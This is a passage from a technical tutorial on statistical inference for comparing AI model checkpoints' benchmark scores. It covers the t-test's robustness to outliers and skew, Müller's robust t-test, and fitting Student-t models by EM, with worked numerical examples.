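Ibragimov and Müller point out in *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference* that the guarantee holds under any dependence among the scales, as long as the scales are independent of the Gaussian values they multiply. A busy afternoon on the provider's servers could therefore make several differences noisier at once without causing extra false positives. If one scale applied to the whole comparison, it would cancel out of t and the test would be exact. The guarantee does not cover an outage that pushes several differences in the same direction, because their signs are then no longer independent.

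### Looser levels and other shapes

The guarantee fails when the critical value is low. In large samples, a cut-off of R = 3 corresponds to t = √3, or about 1.73, which gives a two-sided level of 8.3%. According to Ibragimov and Müller, two-sided tests up to that level are safe for any number of observations, and a two-sided 10% test is safe for up to 14. The same limit applies to a one-sided 5% test, which an evaluator might choose when looking only for an improvement. Beyond 14 observations the loss is trivial, because the large-sample critical value rises only from 1.645 to 1.650.

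At a one-sided 10% level, the critical value needs a larger correction, from 1.28 to 1.39. If an evaluator keeps using 1.28, the false-positive rate can reach 13.9%, which happens when two errors are equally variable and all the others are zero. The usual large-sample 80% interval also uses 1.28, so it can be too narrow.

Error bars of one standard error are even riskier. Readers tend to interpret them as roughly 68% intervals, but Székely's formula guarantees only 50% coverage for scale mixtures. This follows from the limit t → 1. When one value dominates the sample, the true value lies about one standard error from the mean, at the end of the bar. *Robustness of Standard Confidence Intervals for Location Parameters Under Departure from Normality* (Basu and DasGupta, 1995) proves that if the bars are any shorter than one standard error, the lowest coverage over all symmetric single-peaked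 distributions is zero. With eight differences, that applies to any interval with stated coverage below about 65%.

At high coverage levels, Basu and DasGupta find that the t-interval is quite conservative and that its worst case is the uniform distribution, which has no tails at all. Hendriks and colleagues ran 100 million simulations for each of several distributions and sample sizes and found the same pattern. These are the critical values that would give an exact two-sided 5% test:

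| Number of values | Uniform | Gaussian | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.15 | 2.78 | 2.15 |
| 6 | 2.79 | 2.57 | 2.04 |
| 11 | 2.27 | 2.23 | 1.86 |
| 21 | 2.10 | 2.09 | 1.78 |

The t-test is more likely to produce false positives when the differences have light tails than when they have heavy ones. With five Cauchy differences, an evaluator could reject at a t-statistic of 2.15, but the standard cut-off is 2.78. With uniform differences, the standard cut-off is too low, though the gap nearly disappears by 21 values.

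Székely also considers errors that are symmetric but otherwise arbitrary. The worst cases are built from coin flips instead of Gaussian values. Suppose that four of eight errors are zero and each of the other four is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the four have the same sign, R = 4²/4 = 4, which is above the cut-off of 3.55. This happens with probability 2/16, so the nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of 12.5%. To protect against all symmetric errors in large samples, the 97.5% critical value would have to rise from 1.96 to about 2.24. Székely computed this value to three decimals and conjectured, without proving it, that it is exactly √5.

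Something like the coin-flip case could occur in an almost deterministic evaluation where the answer to only one question ever changes. Each difference would be zero or plus or minus one question. Few evaluators would announce an improvement that small, but it could still pass the t-test.

### Skewed scores can have symmetric differences

The t-test uses the differences between the checkpoints' scores, and its false positive rate depends on how those differences are distributed when the checkpoints are equally good. Let X be the newer checkpoint's score and Y the older one's. If both scores have the same distribution and the runs are independent, swapping X and Y changes nothing, so X − Y has the same distribution as Y − X. The differences are therefore symmetric around zero, however skewed the scores are. A crash can only lower a score, but it produces a large negative difference if it happens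 in the newer checkpoint's run and a large positive one if it happens in the older one's, and the two are equally likely.

Fiorio and colleagues construct a heavy-tailed test case by subtracting one Pareto variable from another with the same distribution. The difference is symmetric, although each Pareto variable has a long tail on only one side. When the tails are heavy enough that the variance is infinite but the mean still exists, the t-test with Gaussian critical values rejects slightly too rarely at the 5% level.

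The two runs in a pair don't have to be independent. If they share an outage, their difference is still symmetric as long as the outage would affect either checkpoint equally. Always running the older checkpoint first could break the symmetry, for instance if the servers get busier during the day, so it is better to randomize the order.

Symmetric differences aren't always Gaussian scale mixtures, though. If every crash lowers a score by exactly six points, the differences cluster around −6, 0 and 6, whereas a scale mixture has a single peak. The 5% guarantee doesn't strictly cover this case, but the formula for R suggests that rare crashes pose little risk. With k large errors of equal size and little other noise, R is at most about k, so reaching 3.55 usually takes at least four such errors among eight differences, all with the same sign. If 5% of runs crash, 9.5% of pairs contain exactly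 one crashed run, and the chance of four or more such pairs among eight is about 0.4%.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured false-positive rates for unpaired samples, where the same swapping argument applies to the difference between the two means. When they drew both samples from the same Gaussian, two-peaked or skewed distribution, some other tests gave far too many false positives in small samples, but the ordinary t-test did not. The t-test's false-positive rate rose to about 10% when they compared a Gaussian with a skewed distribution that had the same mean but twice the standard deviation. Two checkpoints with equal average scores can differ in this way if one fails more often than the other, which makes the differences between their scores skewed.

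### How conservative the test is

For symmetric data with moderately heavy tails, the t-test's false-positive rate is usually only a little below its stated level. In 10,000 simulated samples of 30 values from a Student-t distribution with ν = 2, the t-test gave a p-value below 0.10 in 871 samples and below 0.01 in 50. An exact test would average 1,000 and 100. The guarantee doesn't cover the 10% level at this sample size, but the test is still conservative there because a Student-t distribution is far from the worst case.

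Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, derives an approximation that shows how the effect depends on the shape of the data. For a 95% interval from n values,

actual coverage − 95% ≈ (0.117/n) × (0.14κ − 2.12γ²)

Here κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a Gaussian, and γ is the skewness, which is zero for symmetric data. A Student-t distribution with ν = 5 has κ = 6, so the formula gives a coverage of about 95.3% for 30 values drawn from it. The kurtosis term changes sign when the critical value falls below √3, the same threshold as in Székely's large-sample result. The formula requires a finite fourth moment (ν above 4 for a Student-t distribution) and is reliable only for fairly large n.

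Researchers in numerical integration have tested the t-interval on small samples of this kind. Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo, a method for estimating integrals, produces a few independent estimates whose distribution is often nearly symmetric with high kurtosis. *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (2026) describes a study in which the 95% t-interval had inadequate coverage in only 3 of 2,400 test cases. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) recommends the ordinary t-interval with at least ten estimates, based on the same study.

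Intervals can achieve high coverage by being very wide. *Quasi-Monte Carlo confidence intervals using quantiles of randomized nets* (2025) compares t-intervals computed from nine estimates with intervals based on quantiles, which depend less on the most extreme values. As the numerical integration became more precise, the quantile intervals shrank rapidly and kept their intended coverage. Outliers kept the t-intervals much wider, and their coverage rose above 97%.

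### How much power the test loses

In *Fat tails and the t test*, Cook measured the loss of power. He drew 1,000 samples of 20 values from Student-t distributions with a scale of 1, shifted each by 0.8, and counted how often the t-test detected the shift at the 5% level.

| Tail parameter ν | 30 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 (Cauchy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 92% | 87% | 76% | 63% | 45% | 14% |

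Some of this loss is unavoidable, because heavier tails make the data noisier for any method, but much of it is due to the t-test. The large-sample approximation gives the median of 20 values a standard error of about 0.32 for ν = 2 and 0.35 for the Cauchy. A test based on the median should therefore detect the shift roughly 70% of the time for ν = 2 and 60% for the Cauchy. These figures treat the standard error as known, so a real test would do somewhat worse, but not by enough to explain the gap between the t-test's 14% and the median's 60%.

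A significant t-test result is thus good evidence that the checkpoints differ, even if one run was an outlier, provided that the differences would be symmetric if the checkpoints were equal. A non-significant result is much harder to interpret. In the eight-run example, the interval from −1.9 to 2.3 includes the 1.09-point improvement in the seven runs without the outlier, but it also includes no improvement and a substantial decline. A Student-t model gives the outlier less weight and can use more of the information in the other seven runs.

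Lower power also makes the announced improvements less reliable, even though the test is conservative. In the earlier mix of 80 equal pairs of checkpoints and 20 real improvements, with each improvement now the size of Cook's shift, about 10% of the announced improvements are false when the data are nearly Gaussian. For ν = 2, the test detects only 9 of the 20 real improvements, and the share of announced improvements that are false rises to 15%, even if the actual false-positive rate drops to 4%.

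## What if the outliers are real failures that fall mostly on one side?

When one checkpoint fails more often than the other, the differences are skewed, so symmetry no longer limits the t-test's false positives. A handful of runs may contain no failures, and the t-test then shows a clear improvement even if the two checkpoints have the same average score. A Student-t model produces this error more often because it also gives little weight to failures that do appear. The result is an error only if the evaluator wants to know the average difference, since the improvement in an ordinary run is real.

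### A small gain in most runs and a large loss in a few

Suppose the newer checkpoint scores 1 point higher than the older one in 95% of matched pairs and 19 points lower in the other 5%. The mean difference is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0. A training recipe could produce this pattern if it usually helps but occasionally makes training unstable, as in the two PolyPythias runs with loss spikes. A checkpoint could also produce it by sometimes making an early mistake in a benchmark that consists of one long chain of decisions.

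The probability that none of the eight pairs contains a failure is 0.95⁸, or 66%. In that case, all eight differences are close to 1. If ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, t is typically around 9, and the evaluator reports a clear improvement. The table shows the other likely outcomes, leaving out ordinary noise.

| Failures among eight pairs | Probability | Mean difference | t |
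|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.3% | 1.0 | very large |
| 1 | 27.9% | −1.5 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 5.1% | −4.0 | −1.22 |
| 3 | 0.5% | −6.5 | −1.78 |

The cut-off for eight differences is 2.365, so the nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of about 66%. Almost every false positive favours the newer checkpoint. When failures do appear, they inflate the standard error so much that the test almost never shows a decline.

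More runs lower the false-positive rate, but not steadily. It is 36% with 20 pairs, 8% with 50, and about 12% with 100. The rate rises again at 100 because a sample of that size can include one or two failures and still show a significant gain.

These figures depend on the ordinary noise being small compared with the 1-point gain. If each run had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of the coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a test on eight pairs without outliers would detect a 1-point gain only about a fifth of the time. The false-positive rate would then be roughly 14%, still nearly three times the stated level.

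Every skewed distribution contains something like this example. Pinelis proves in *Student's t-Test Without Symmetry Conditions* that any mean-zero distribution is a mixture of mean-zero distributions with at most two possible values each. If the distribution is symmetric, each value x can be paired with −x, while in the example, +1 is paired with −19.

Pinelis uses these pairs to correct a statistic closely related to the t-statistic. The corrected version divides the sum of the differences by half the square root of the sum of the squared distances between partners. For eight clean runs that is 8 / (½√(8 × 20²)) = 0.28, which is far from significant. But the evaluator must know that −19 is the partner of +1 to apply the correction. Pinelis suggests estimating the pairing from the data, but eight clean runs contain no information about it.

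### Why a Student-t model doesn't help with the mean

If no failure appears, a Student-t model fits eight values close to 1 and gives a narrow interval around 1, much as the t-test does. With one failure, the t-test's mean drops to −1.5 and the result is no longer significant. In a Student-t model with ν = 3 and the same 0.3 points of ordinary noise, that failure moves the fitted centre by less than 0.01 points, and the fit still shows a clear improvement. Since 94% of samples contain at most one failure, the Student-t model would have a false-positive rate of at least about 94% if used to test the mean difference.

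The centre of the Student-t distribution equals its mean only because the distribution is symmetric, and these differences are far from symmetric. With more data, the fitted centre would settle near 1, which accurately describes an ordinary run but doesn't estimate the mean. When the skew is milder, the fitted centre also depends on the choice of ν, so the median is easier to interpret.

### Mean difference, typical difference and failure rate

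The exact quantity that a comparison is meant to estimate is called the estimand. In this example there are three plausible ones: the mean difference is 0, the typical difference is +1 and the newer checkpoint's extra failure rate is 5%. If g is the typical gain, L the loss in a failed run and f the failure rate, they are related by

mean difference = (1 − f) × g − f × L

With g = 1 and L = 19, the mean difference is +0.2 points if the failure rate f is 4% and −0.2 if it is 6%, with the sign changing at 5%. Eight pairs without a failure can't show whether f is above or below 5%, because the 95% upper limit on f is still 31%.

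The mean difference matters most to someone who will use the checkpoint many times and has to accept every result, because the total number of tasks solved depends on the average. It is also the right quantity for budgeting, since even a few very expensive runs have to be paid for.

The typical difference is more useful when failures are easy to notice and rerunning takes little compute. At a 5% failure rate, a team that restarts every failed training run would need about 1.05 attempts per success, and a 1-point gain could easily be worth the 5% of extra compute to that team. The same reasoning doesn't apply to failures that nobody notices until later.

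The failure rate matters when the checkpoint runs unattended and a single failure does serious harm. At a 5% failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in 20 runs is 64%. Comparing failure rates takes far more runs than most evaluators can carry out. If the older checkpoint never failed and the newer one failed 5% of the time, an evaluator would need about 160 runs of each to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference with Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions.

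### Errors and genuine extremes

As Müller (2020) notes in *A More Robust t-Test*, the classic literature on robust statistics assumes that a small fraction of the observations are contamination from outside the population of interest. Müller instead defines the estimand by the distribution that produced the data, extremes included. The right view depends on whether the extreme values are measurement errors or part of the population.

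Amar's supply-chain games contained both kinds of failure. Luna's rate-limit failures don't measure how well the model manages a company. DeepSeek's overlong reasoning was the model's own behaviour. However, the evaluator chose the output limit, and a user with a higher limit might see fewer failures.

If a faulty server caused the 19-point losses, a Student-t model would help by giving those runs little weight, since the evaluator wants to compare the checkpoints without the fault. If the newer checkpoint caused them, giving them less weight shifts the comparison from average performance to performance on typical runs. Two evaluators who assume different causes could therefore disagree about whether the improvement is real, even with the same data and model. They need to determine the cause from logs, using rules for excluding runs that they set in advance.

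Müller also mentions the compromise of winsorizing the data (replacing values beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself) and then testing the mean. The estimand is then the mean of the winsorized population. If the limit is −5 points, the mean difference in the example becomes 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = +0.7. That could be a reasonable summary if all losses of 5 points or more are equally bad for the user, but an evaluator who reports it has to state the limit.

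### Why no test of the mean is always safe

Bahadur and Savage proved that no useful test of the mean works for every distribution (*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, 1956).

Suppose one new checkpoint beats the old one by 1 point in every run, while another beats it by 1 point in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and loses by 9,999 points in the remaining run. The second checkpoint's mean difference from the old one is zero. Accuracy could not fall that far, but an unbounded metric could. A sample of eight paired runs from the second checkpoint will look identical to one from the first 99.92% of the time. Any test that usually detects the first checkpoint's improvement must therefore usually give a false alarm for the second.

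Making the extreme value rarer and larger brings the two probabilities as close together as we like. So if a test keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% for every distribution with mean zero, its power can't exceed 5% against any alternative. An evaluator could do as well by ignoring the data and reporting a difference at random 5% of the time. This holds even if every distribution has a finite mean, variance and higher moments.

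The same argument rules out useful confidence intervals. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains another consequence, which is that without further assumptions, no amount of data can put an upper limit on the gap between the mean and the median. This matters for Student-t models because an evaluator can't use the observed runs alone to show that the typical difference is a safe substitute for the mean.

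Solving this problem requires an assumption about the extremes. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, look for intervals with at least the stated coverage for every allowed distribution and every sample size, a standard that bootstrap and Gaussian methods don't meet. One option is to assume that the data lie between known bounds. Accuracies do, but their bounds are too wide to help much in small samples. A difference can't be below −100 points, and after eight clean pairs the failure rate could be as high as 31%, so the 95% lower confidence limit on the mean difference is about −30 points. If the evaluator somehow knew that no failure could lower a score by more than 19 points, that limit would be about −5.

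### How far the t-statistic can be from its table

For any one distribution with finite variance, the t-statistic is close to Gaussian in large samples, and statisticians often use this to justify the t-test for non-Gaussian data. But how large the sample has to be depends on the distribution. Romano (2004), in *On Non‐parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t‐test, and Related Problems*, points out that for most nonparametric classes of distributions, the t-test's worst-case false-positive rate is 100% at every sample size.

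*On the T-test* (Novak, 2020) proves that, in large samples, the probability given by the Gaussian or Student-t table can be wrong by a quarter or more. Whatever cut-off the evaluator chooses, an error this large occurs for at least one distribution with mean zero, variance one and bounded values, though the limit on the values can differ from one distribution to another.

A quarter is the minimum error at every cut-off, and the error can be much larger at the usual ones. Novak's proof uses the same kind of distribution as the example above, but with a failure probability of p instead of 5%. If p = 1/n, a sample of n values contains no failures with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 37% as n grows. For large n, the t-test therefore indicates an improvement at least about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

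Novak also derives the distribution that t follows when failures are rare. If K is the number of failures in the sample and np is the expected number, t is approximately

(np − K) / √K

where K follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. For eight pairs and a 5% failure rate, np is 0.4, so one failure gives t = −0.6, as in the table. With no failures the formula gives infinity. The distribution of t has separate peaks for zero, one and two failures, and looks nothing like a bell curve.

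Bounding the scores doesn't prevent this, because t stays the same when all the differences shrink in proportion. Suppose one run in 9,500 loses 95 points and every other run gains 0.01 points. With 1,000 pairs and no other noise, the false-positive rate would be about 90%. In a real evaluation, ordinary noise would hide a 0.01-point gain. This problem therefore affects low-noise evaluations more than noisy ones, although low-noise evaluations seem more trustworthy.

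Novak recommends first checking whether a Gaussian or some other approximation is accurate enough, using an explicit bound on its error. The bound for the Gaussian case is too loose for small sets of evaluation runs. Even if the data are exactly Gaussian, it takes about 1.4 million observations to get the bound down to 0.01, the threshold Novak gives as an example.

### Müller's test

Müller assumes that the far tails follow a regular pattern, which is a weaker assumption than known limits. The test sets aside the k largest and k smallest observations and treats the average of the rest as Gaussian. It models the extremes with extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. In the heavy tails this theory covers, the probability of a value above w is roughly proportional to w^(−1/ξ), where ξ is the tail index. For a Student-t distribution, ξ is 1/ν, and the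 variance is finite only if ξ is below ½.

Removing the extremes shifts the mean of the remaining values. In the 95%/5% example, the overall mean is 0, but the mean without the failures is 1. In general, if a value falls in the removed tail with probability q and values there have average size M, the mean of the remaining values is off by qM/(1 − q). Here that is 0.05 × 19/0.95 = 1. Müller's test must estimate this shift from the extreme values it set aside. It is more cautious when those values are large, and also when they are far apart, since wide gaps suggest that even larger values are possible.

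The default version uses k = 8 and needs at least 50 observations, while a version with k = 4 needs at least 25. The table gives false-positive rates from Müller's simulations of nominal 5% tests with 50 observations. The bootstrap column is for the symmetric version, which resamples the data with replacement and sets the cut-off from the resulting spread of |t|.

| Distribution | t-test | Bootstrap | Müller's test |
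|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5.0% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| Log-normal (skewed) | 10.0% | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Pareto, ξ = 0.4 (heavy tail on one side) | 13.6% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| 95% narrow Gaussian, 5% log-normal | 18.8% | 18.1% | 12.2% |

Müller's test does much better than the others on skewed data. It also did much better on real incomes of mortgage applicants, split into 300 groups, where the t-test's false-positive rate with 100 observations was below 10% in only about 40% of the groups. For Gaussian data, the new test's intervals are only about 10% longer at 50 observations. For the symmetric Student-t data, they are 44% longer than those of a t-test adjusted to an exact 5% level, and the extra length has no benefit because the ordinary t-test already controlled false positives there.

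The last row is the closest to occasional failures, and even the new test gives false alarms there more than twice as often as it should. The false alarm rate falls to 7.9% with 100 observations and 3.2% with 500. With 50 observations, 7.7% of samples contain no value from the rarer component. A failure mode quite separate from ordinary variation would probably be even harder to handle, because the ordinary runs would contain no unusually wide gaps as evidence of it.

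*A More Robust t-Test* (Müller, 2025), the final version of the paper, appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. Its abstract describes the same approach and reports that it also controls false positives much better when comparing two means.

### What resampling can and can't add

Evaluators often use the bootstrap when they doubt that their data are Gaussian. If the third moment (the average cubed value) is finite, the bootstrap improves on the Gaussian approximation in large samples. Müller proves that this advantage disappears when the distribution has a heavy Pareto-like tail on one side and a finite variance but no finite third moment (ξ between ⅓ and ½).

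Only a few samples from such a distribution contain a value large enough to distort the t-statistic, but those few cause most of the error in the Gaussian approximation. The bootstrap only reuses values in the sample, so it usually underestimates how heavy the tail is. The 95%/5% example is an extreme case. If all eight differences are close to 1, every value in every resample is close to 1, and the bootstrap indicates an improvement even though there is none on average.

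For ξ = 0.4, the error of the Gaussian approximation shrinks no faster than n^(−0.25), so halving it takes at least 16 times as many observations. Müller's approach with k = 8 improves the guaranteed rate only to about n^(−0.28). The simulations therefore support the new test more strongly than the theory does.

None of this helps an evaluator with five or ten runs, which are too few even for the k = 4 version. That evaluator can use a Student-t model or a median to make a claim about the typical difference, and report separately how many runs failed. A claim about the mean needs outside evidence that large failures are rare, such as logs from many other runs of the same checkpoint.

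## How does a Student-t model treat an extreme run?

A Student-t model keeps an extreme run in the data but gives it very little weight when estimating the centre. For the eight invented differences that end with −6.0, the fitted centre is 1.06 points with a standard error of 0.18, compared with a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.89 from the t-test. The extreme run still widens the error bars, and with only five runs it can widen them enough to hide an improvement.

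### What a distant value costs

With z = (x − μ)/σ again standing for the distance from the centre in scale units, the full density of the Student-t model is

f(x) = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (Γ(ν/2) √(πν) σ) × (1 + z²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The part before the multiplication sign, apart from the σ, only makes the total probability equal to one. The likelihood of a set of differences is the product of their densities. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the μ and σ that make this product as large as possible. *Robust Regression with Student's T* (Ng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same likelihood for regression in general. Matched differences are the simplest case, with the centre as the only coefficient. ν is fixed at 4 until the next section.

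Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with. Each difference then lowers the log-likelihood by z²/2 under a Gaussian model and by ((ν+1)/2) × ln(1 + z²/ν) under a Student-t model, where z is the difference's scaled distance from the centre.

| Distance from the centre, in scale units | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost under a Gaussian | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 512 |
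| Cost under a Student-t, ν = 4 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 13.9 |

Within about two units of the centre, the Gaussian and Student-t penalties are nearly the same. Further out, doubling the distance quadruples the Gaussian penalty but adds only about 3.5 to the Student-t penalty. If a run is 16 units from the centre, moving the centre one unit towards it reduces that run's Gaussian penalty by 15.5, which can easily outweigh a worse fit to the other runs. The same move reduces its Student-t penalty by only about 0.3, so the centre stays near the other runs.

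### A Gaussian whose variance changes from run to run

Student-t distributions are Gaussian scale mixtures, the family for which the false positive rate of the 5% t-test stays at or below 5%. When ν = 4, a value x is drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ²/q, where q is the average of the squares of four independent standard Gaussian values. On average q is 1, but it is sometimes close to zero, which makes the variance very large. The standard deviation is more than 3.2σ in about 1.8% of draws when ν = 4 and in 25% when ν = 1. As ν grows, q tends to be closer to 1, so the model approaches a Gaussian.

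Nobody has to believe that a benchmark run really works this way. The construction is useful because if we knew each run's q, the problem would be an ordinary Gaussian one with unequal variances, and the best estimate of μ would be an average weighted by q. We don't know q, but x carries some information about it. Before we see x, the density of q is proportional to q^(ν/2 − 1) × e^(−νq/2). The Gaussian density of x, seen as a function of q, is proportional to q^(1/2) × e^(−qz²/2). Multiplying the two gives

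q^((ν+1)/2 − 1) × e^(−q(ν + z²)/2)

This is a gamma distribution, and its mean is

w = (ν + 1) / (ν + z²) = (ν + 1) / (ν + (x − μ)²/σ²)

The run's weight is w. For ν = 4, it is 1.25 at the centre, 1 at one scale unit from the centre, 0.25 at four and about 0.02 at sixteen. A run far from the others probably had a large variance, so the model treats it as an imprecise measurement. A weight of 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation about seven times σ.

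### The fitting procedure

We can also get the weights from the likelihood without mentioning q. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to μ to zero gives Σ w(x − μ) = 0, and doing the same for σ gives nσ² = Σ w(x − μ)². These look like the formulas for an ordinary mean and variance, except that the weights depend on the μ and σ we are trying to find. The solution is to guess and repeat:

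1. Start with rough values of μ and σ.
2. Compute the weight of every difference.
3. Replace μ with the weighted mean, Σwx / Σw.
4. Replace σ² with Σw(x − μ)² / n, using the new μ.
5. Return to step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

Lange, Little and Taylor made this procedure part of a general framework for maximum likelihood with Student-t errors in 1989. It is an example of the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating missing quantities (here the q's) and fitting the model as if those estimates were data. No pass can lower the likelihood. *EM Algorithm* (Meng, 2006) uses the Student-t model as its main illustration. *ML Estimation of the t Distribution Using EM and Its Extensions* (Liu and Rubin, 1995) describes faster versions for when ν is also unknown, with the same steady convergence to a local maximum.

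Once the fit has converged, the weights add up to n, which provides a useful check. Dividing by Σw instead of n in step 4 therefore gives the same answer, and Meng reports that this change cut the number of passes by 90% in some examples.

### Fitting the eight differences

Suppose we start from the ordinary mean, 0.20, and the ordinary standard deviation, 2.36 (dividing by n). These are poor starting values because the outlier distorts both. The outlier, −6.0, is only 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, so its first weight is 0.46. Even this weight moves the centre to 0.71 and shrinks the scale to 1.67. The next two weights, 0.25 and 0.15, move the centre to 0.88 and then 0.96. The fit converges to μ = 1.06 and σ = 0.44.

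| Difference | Distance from the centre, in scale units | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.21 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.25 |
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.09 |
| 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.07 |
| −6.0 | −16.1 | 0.02 |

The standard error comes from the information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. Ng and colleagues give the expected information about a regression coefficient, which for a simple centre is (ν+1)/((ν+3)σ²) per run. With ν = 4, σ² = 0.193 and eight runs, the total is 8 × 5/(7 × 0.193) = 29.7. The standard error is one over the square root of that total, or 0.18. Using the curvature observed in these data instead of its expected value gives a standard error of 0.17.

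The centre is therefore 5.8 standard errors above zero. Unlike the t statistic, this ratio has no exact table of critical values for eight runs. The interval is 0.70 to 1.42 with the Gaussian multiplier of 1.96, and 0.63 to 1.50 with the t-test's 2.365. Both intervals are well above zero, so the improvement is clear if the claim is about the typical difference rather than the mean.

In the earlier section, changing the eighth difference could move t almost anywhere between −1 and 11. Here are the Student-t fits for the same values of that difference, plus a fit for 2.5.

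| Eighth difference | Its weight | Centre | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 0.10 | 11.0 |
| 2.5 | 0.29 | 1.15 | 0.16 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 1.11 | 0.18 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 1.09 | 0.19 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1.08 | 0.19 | 5.8 |
| −6 | 0.02 | 1.06 | 0.18 | 5.8 |
| −20 | 0.002 | 1.08 | 0.19 | 5.8 |
| −100 | 0.0001 | 1.08 | 0.19 | 5.8 |

In a Student-t fit, a difference of 2.5 moves the centre more than a difference of 100 does. A run's influence on the centre is its weight times its distance, (ν+1)z/(ν + z²), where ν is the degrees of freedom and z is the distance from the centre in scale units. This influence is largest at z = √ν, or 2 when ν = 4, and then falls towards zero, whereas in a Gaussian fit it keeps growing with distance. Borderline outliers therefore affect a Student-t fit most, because they are some distance from the centre but still keep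 much of their weight.

### Why the outlier still widens the error bars

The −6.0 run has a weight of only 0.02, but it still accounts for 62% of the fitted σ². This is because σ² depends on squared distances, and 0.02 times the run's squared distance of about 50 is roughly 1. If we drop the run and refit the other seven, the centre hardly moves (1.08), but σ falls from 0.44 to 0.26 and the standard error from 0.18 to 0.12.

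Gagnon and Hayashi (2023), in *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression*, describe exactly what remains of an outlier as it moves away from the other data. They work with the Bayesian version of the model, which multiplies the likelihood by a prior distribution for μ and σ to get a posterior distribution, from which the estimates and intervals come. For a very distant x, the 1 in the density no longer matters and neither does μ. The density is then proportional to

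(1/σ) × (|x|/σ)^(−(ν+1)) = σ^ν × |x|^(−(ν+1))

The factor containing x doesn't depend on μ or σ, so it doesn't affect the posterior. The remaining factor, σ^ν, doesn't contain μ, so the outlier no longer shifts the centre, but it still favours larger scales. Gagnon and Hayashi call this partial rejection. Doubling σ multiplies σ^ν by 16 when ν = 4 and by 2 when ν = 1.

They illustrated the effect by fitting a straight line to 20 simulated points with Gaussian errors, moving one of them further and further off the line. The table shows the posterior standard deviation of the slope when that point is infinitely far away and when it is missing.

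| ν | Point infinitely far away | Point missing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.035 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.038 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.040 | 80% |

With 20 points and ν = 4, an extreme run increases the standard error modestly. With the eight differences, the increase is about 60%, because each run is a larger share of the data.

### How many outliers the model can take

The equation for σ shows when the fit fails. For a remote outlier, w(x − μ)² approaches (ν+1)σ², however far away it is. With k such outliers, nσ² equals the sum over the ordinary runs plus k(ν+1)σ², so

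σ² = (Σ w(x − μ)² over the ordinary runs) / (n − k(ν+1))

With eight runs, one outlier and ν = 4, the divisor is 3. If the share of outliers, k/n, reaches 1/(ν+1), the divisor is zero and σ no longer has a finite limit as the outliers move away. This share is called the breakdown point, because at that level outliers can make a method's estimates arbitrarily wrong. It is 20% for ν = 4 and 50% for the Cauchy, and shrinks towards zero as the model approaches a Gaussian. Duembgen and Tyler prove that the breakdown point is 1/(q+ν) for whole-number ν in q dimensions, which gives 1/(ν+1) for a single score. *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures* credits an earlier proof by Tyler (1994) that it is at least 1/(ν+1) when the centre and scale are fitted together.

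Two outliers in eight runs (25%) are too many for a Student-t model with ν = 4. If we replace the 0.7 in our example with a second −6.0, the fitted centre falls to 0.51 and the standard error rises to 0.85. The improvement is no longer detectable, although six of the eight runs still show it. A Cauchy fit to the same data gives a centre of 1.14 with a standard error of 0.15.

Five runs are a more common case, and there a single outlier is exactly 20%. Take the five differences from the first table of scores and replace 2.3 with −6.0:

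| Method | Centre or mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | −0.16 | 1.47 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 1.07 | 0.69 |
| Student-t, ν = 1 (Cauchy) | 1.21 | 0.26 |

The ν = 4 fit gives a sensible estimate of the centre, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the breakdown point, the estimated scale grows roughly with the square root of the outlier's distance. Moving the outlier from −6.0 to −100 leaves the centre at 1.07 and raises the standard error to 2.6.

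With five runs, the outlier's distance relative to the gap the evaluator wants to detect therefore matters a lot. Outliers also make up 20% of the five real differences between two sampling methods on grade-school mathematics, where four are near 1.7 points and one is 3.51. A Student-t fit with ν = 4 gives a centre of 1.71 and a standard error of 0.08, while the t-test gives 2.06 and 0.36. The four ordinary differences alone have a standard error of about 0.014, so the outlier greatly reduces precision here too, but the gain between the sampling methods is so large that the lost precision doesn't matter.

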